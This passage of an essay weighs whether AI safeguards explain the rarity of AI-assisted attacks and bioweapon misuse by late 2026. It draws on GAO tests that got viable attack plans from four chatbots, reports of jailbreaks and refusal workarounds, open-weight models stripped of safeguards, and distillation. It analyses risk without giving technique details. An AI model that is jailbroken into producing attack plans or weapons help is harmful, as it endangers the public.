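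The experts' 0.4% estimate applies to a hypothetical scenario, not to the world as of December 2026. The scenario also required the most capable models to stay closed and major economies to make screening mandatory, and neither condition has been met.

### Signs that they don't

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) obtained viable attack plans from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok despite the chatbots' safeguards, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the four companies said they continually test their systems, use several layers of security and have improved their models and safeguards since the tests. GAO's Kevin Walsh acknowledged those assurances but concluded that the technology "can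 be dangerous" in its current state.

If all four leading chatbots could produce a viable plan, as GAO found, then safeguards are a poor explanation for why AI-assisted bombings have been rare. Something else must have held most people back, such as a lack of desire or the difficulty of carrying out the plan. GAO's result is not a test of the classifiers that companies built for biological and chemical weapons, because the plans involved neither.

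Real users have got past safeguards too. Boko Haram's trainers taught commanders how to get around refusals, and experts judged some of ChatGPT's answers about poisons and biological weapons "deadly accurate". The Next Web reports that the research group FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many subjects in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's record with its classifiers is therefore not a good guide to how well safeguards work across the industry.

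An attacker can choose the least protected service. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", meaning that a slightly weaker model with no safeguards can be more dangerous than the best model with good ones. If one company has strong safeguards, attackers can still use the most capable model that lacks them, so the protection gained depends on how much less capable that model is.

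### How far behind open models are

Open-weight models make it possible to test whether safeguards explain the gap. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, and no company can monitor or ban them. If safeguards on closed models were the main barrier to an attack, harm should follow once people can download equally capable models.

In October 2023, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* examined a version of Meta's Llama 2 whose safeguards someone had removed for about $200. It predicted that releasing the weights of a sufficiently powerful future model would spread the ability to acquire weapons of mass destruction, even if the original model had perfect safeguards. Llama 2 was far too weak to test this prediction.

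Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained versions of them for misuse to see how dangerous they could become. These versions were still less capable on average than o3, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI thought the release might still add some biological risk, and expected that even small open models could eventually reach its High threshold.

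Open models have since become much more capable. Several groups have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
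| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Overall | About 3 months |

The British figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), about a Chinese company's model. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, contains both the overall estimate for the Epoch Capabilities Index and the October estimate. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated the latest figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The estimates are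 based on different tests, so the table doesn't show that the gap in hacking widened between the summer and October.

Distillation may help keep the gap small. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to a covert campaign by Alibaba, and says it has disrupted distillation by seven Chinese labs since February. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the copied answers contained little about either. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but the risk it describes doesn't depend on that interest.

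### Hacking after the downloads

In hacking, harm did rise after capable open models appeared. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights by late July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, although nobody was defending the network. The NCSC dates the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks to September and says attackers combined hacking frameworks with cheap open models.

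This timing fits the safeguards explanation, but the frameworks were spreading at about the same time and could have caused much of the rise on their own. Criminals had also used Claude for large thefts before the autumn, so the safeguards on closed models were not keeping AI out of serious hacking. Price may have mattered as much as missing safeguards. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

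Chinese developers have also taken some precautions. In August, Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. The delay was far too short for the world to prepare for the model. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

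Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the gain between the two models. Further training may also undo this kind of filtering. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a study in which researchers did this with a biological AI model.

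Restricting access to a model for the few months before open models catch up is valuable if defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, and a software company can fix many flaws in half a year. Tom Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, therefore went too far when he argued in June that progress in open models had made the debate over restricting access to Mythos moot. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 during the break-in by OpenAI's models. The delay is less useful against biological weapons, because governments can't develop vaccines and pass screening laws as quickly as a company can repair software.

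### What is known about biology

Studies in 2026 found that open models had become capable in biology and were more willing than closed ones to answer dangerous questions. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. SaferAI also tested ability, and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that had both beneficial and harmful uses.

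This doesn't mean a novice can use an open model to make a weapon. In the small trial of Beam, most of the people who used Kimi K3 scored zero. Trials like this are the best public evidence on how much open models help novices, but this one tested planning, not laboratory work.

The safeguards that companies introduced in 2025 were probably much less protective by mid-2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after it began treating new models as High capability in biology. If GLM-5.2 is about as strong in biology as in other areas, anyone has been able to download a model of that class since June 16. Almost six months later, nobody has publicly connected such a model to a biological attack.

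Those six months without an epidemic are only weak evidence against the idea that safeguards alone kept the models of 2025 from leading to one, because an epidemic would be unlikely in so short a time even without safeguards. A failed attempt or an arrest would be a more likely early sign, but no company can see what people ask a model they run on their own computers. Many users would still leave a trace, because the largest models need expensive hardware and most people would have to rent access from a company that could keep records.

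There has been little time to observe misuse of the stronger models of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that Anthropic thought had probably crossed the novice threshold, dates from April. If open models lag by three to seven months, one of similar ability would appear between July and November, but no published test shows that an open model has matched Mythos Preview in biology. Someone who downloaded such a model in November would probably still be learning to grow cells in December.

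### Why a successful warning looks like a false one

Suppose engineers warn a town that its river will flood, and the town builds a levee. If the streets stay dry the next year, residents can't tell from that alone whether the levee held back a flood or the warning was wrong and the levee a waste of money. A water mark on the levee above the height of the old riverbank would show that it held back a flood.

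A forecast is self-defeating if it prompts people to prevent what it predicts, and such a forecast cannot practically be judged by counting catastrophes. On the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the yearly risk of an epidemic would be 0.3% if AI added nothing to it, and 0.4% if AI were dangerous but the full set of precautions worked. A year without an epidemic is therefore almost equally likely in both cases (99.7% and 99.6%). Someone who began with even odds would need almost 1,100 such years to reach three-to-one odds that the forecast was a false alarm.

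Researchers therefore have to look for water marks, which would be evidence of what happens at the safeguards or in places without them.

| Evidence | If the warning was right and safeguards worked | If it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with safeguards turned off | Novices do much better with the model | Novices do little better |
| People whose requests the classifiers block | Some persist for weeks, and police find that they have materials | Nearly all are curious or doing legitimate work |
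| Release of an equally capable open model | Serious attempts increase, or existing plotters get further | Attempts and progress stay the same |

In Active Site's trial, novices using mid-2025 models without the usual biology classifiers gained no significant advantage in the laboratory. Classifiers were therefore probably not what prevented novices from causing an epidemic with those models. A trial with late-2026 models could have a different result. If novices gained a large advantage, it would be much more credible that safeguards explain the gap between forecasts and observed misuse since April.

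AI companies hold most of the evidence about blocked users. They could publish how many people kept asking for help with a weapon after repeated refusals, how many of these people they reported to the police, and what the police found. A count of blocked requests would be almost useless because it would rise whenever a company made its classifier stricter.
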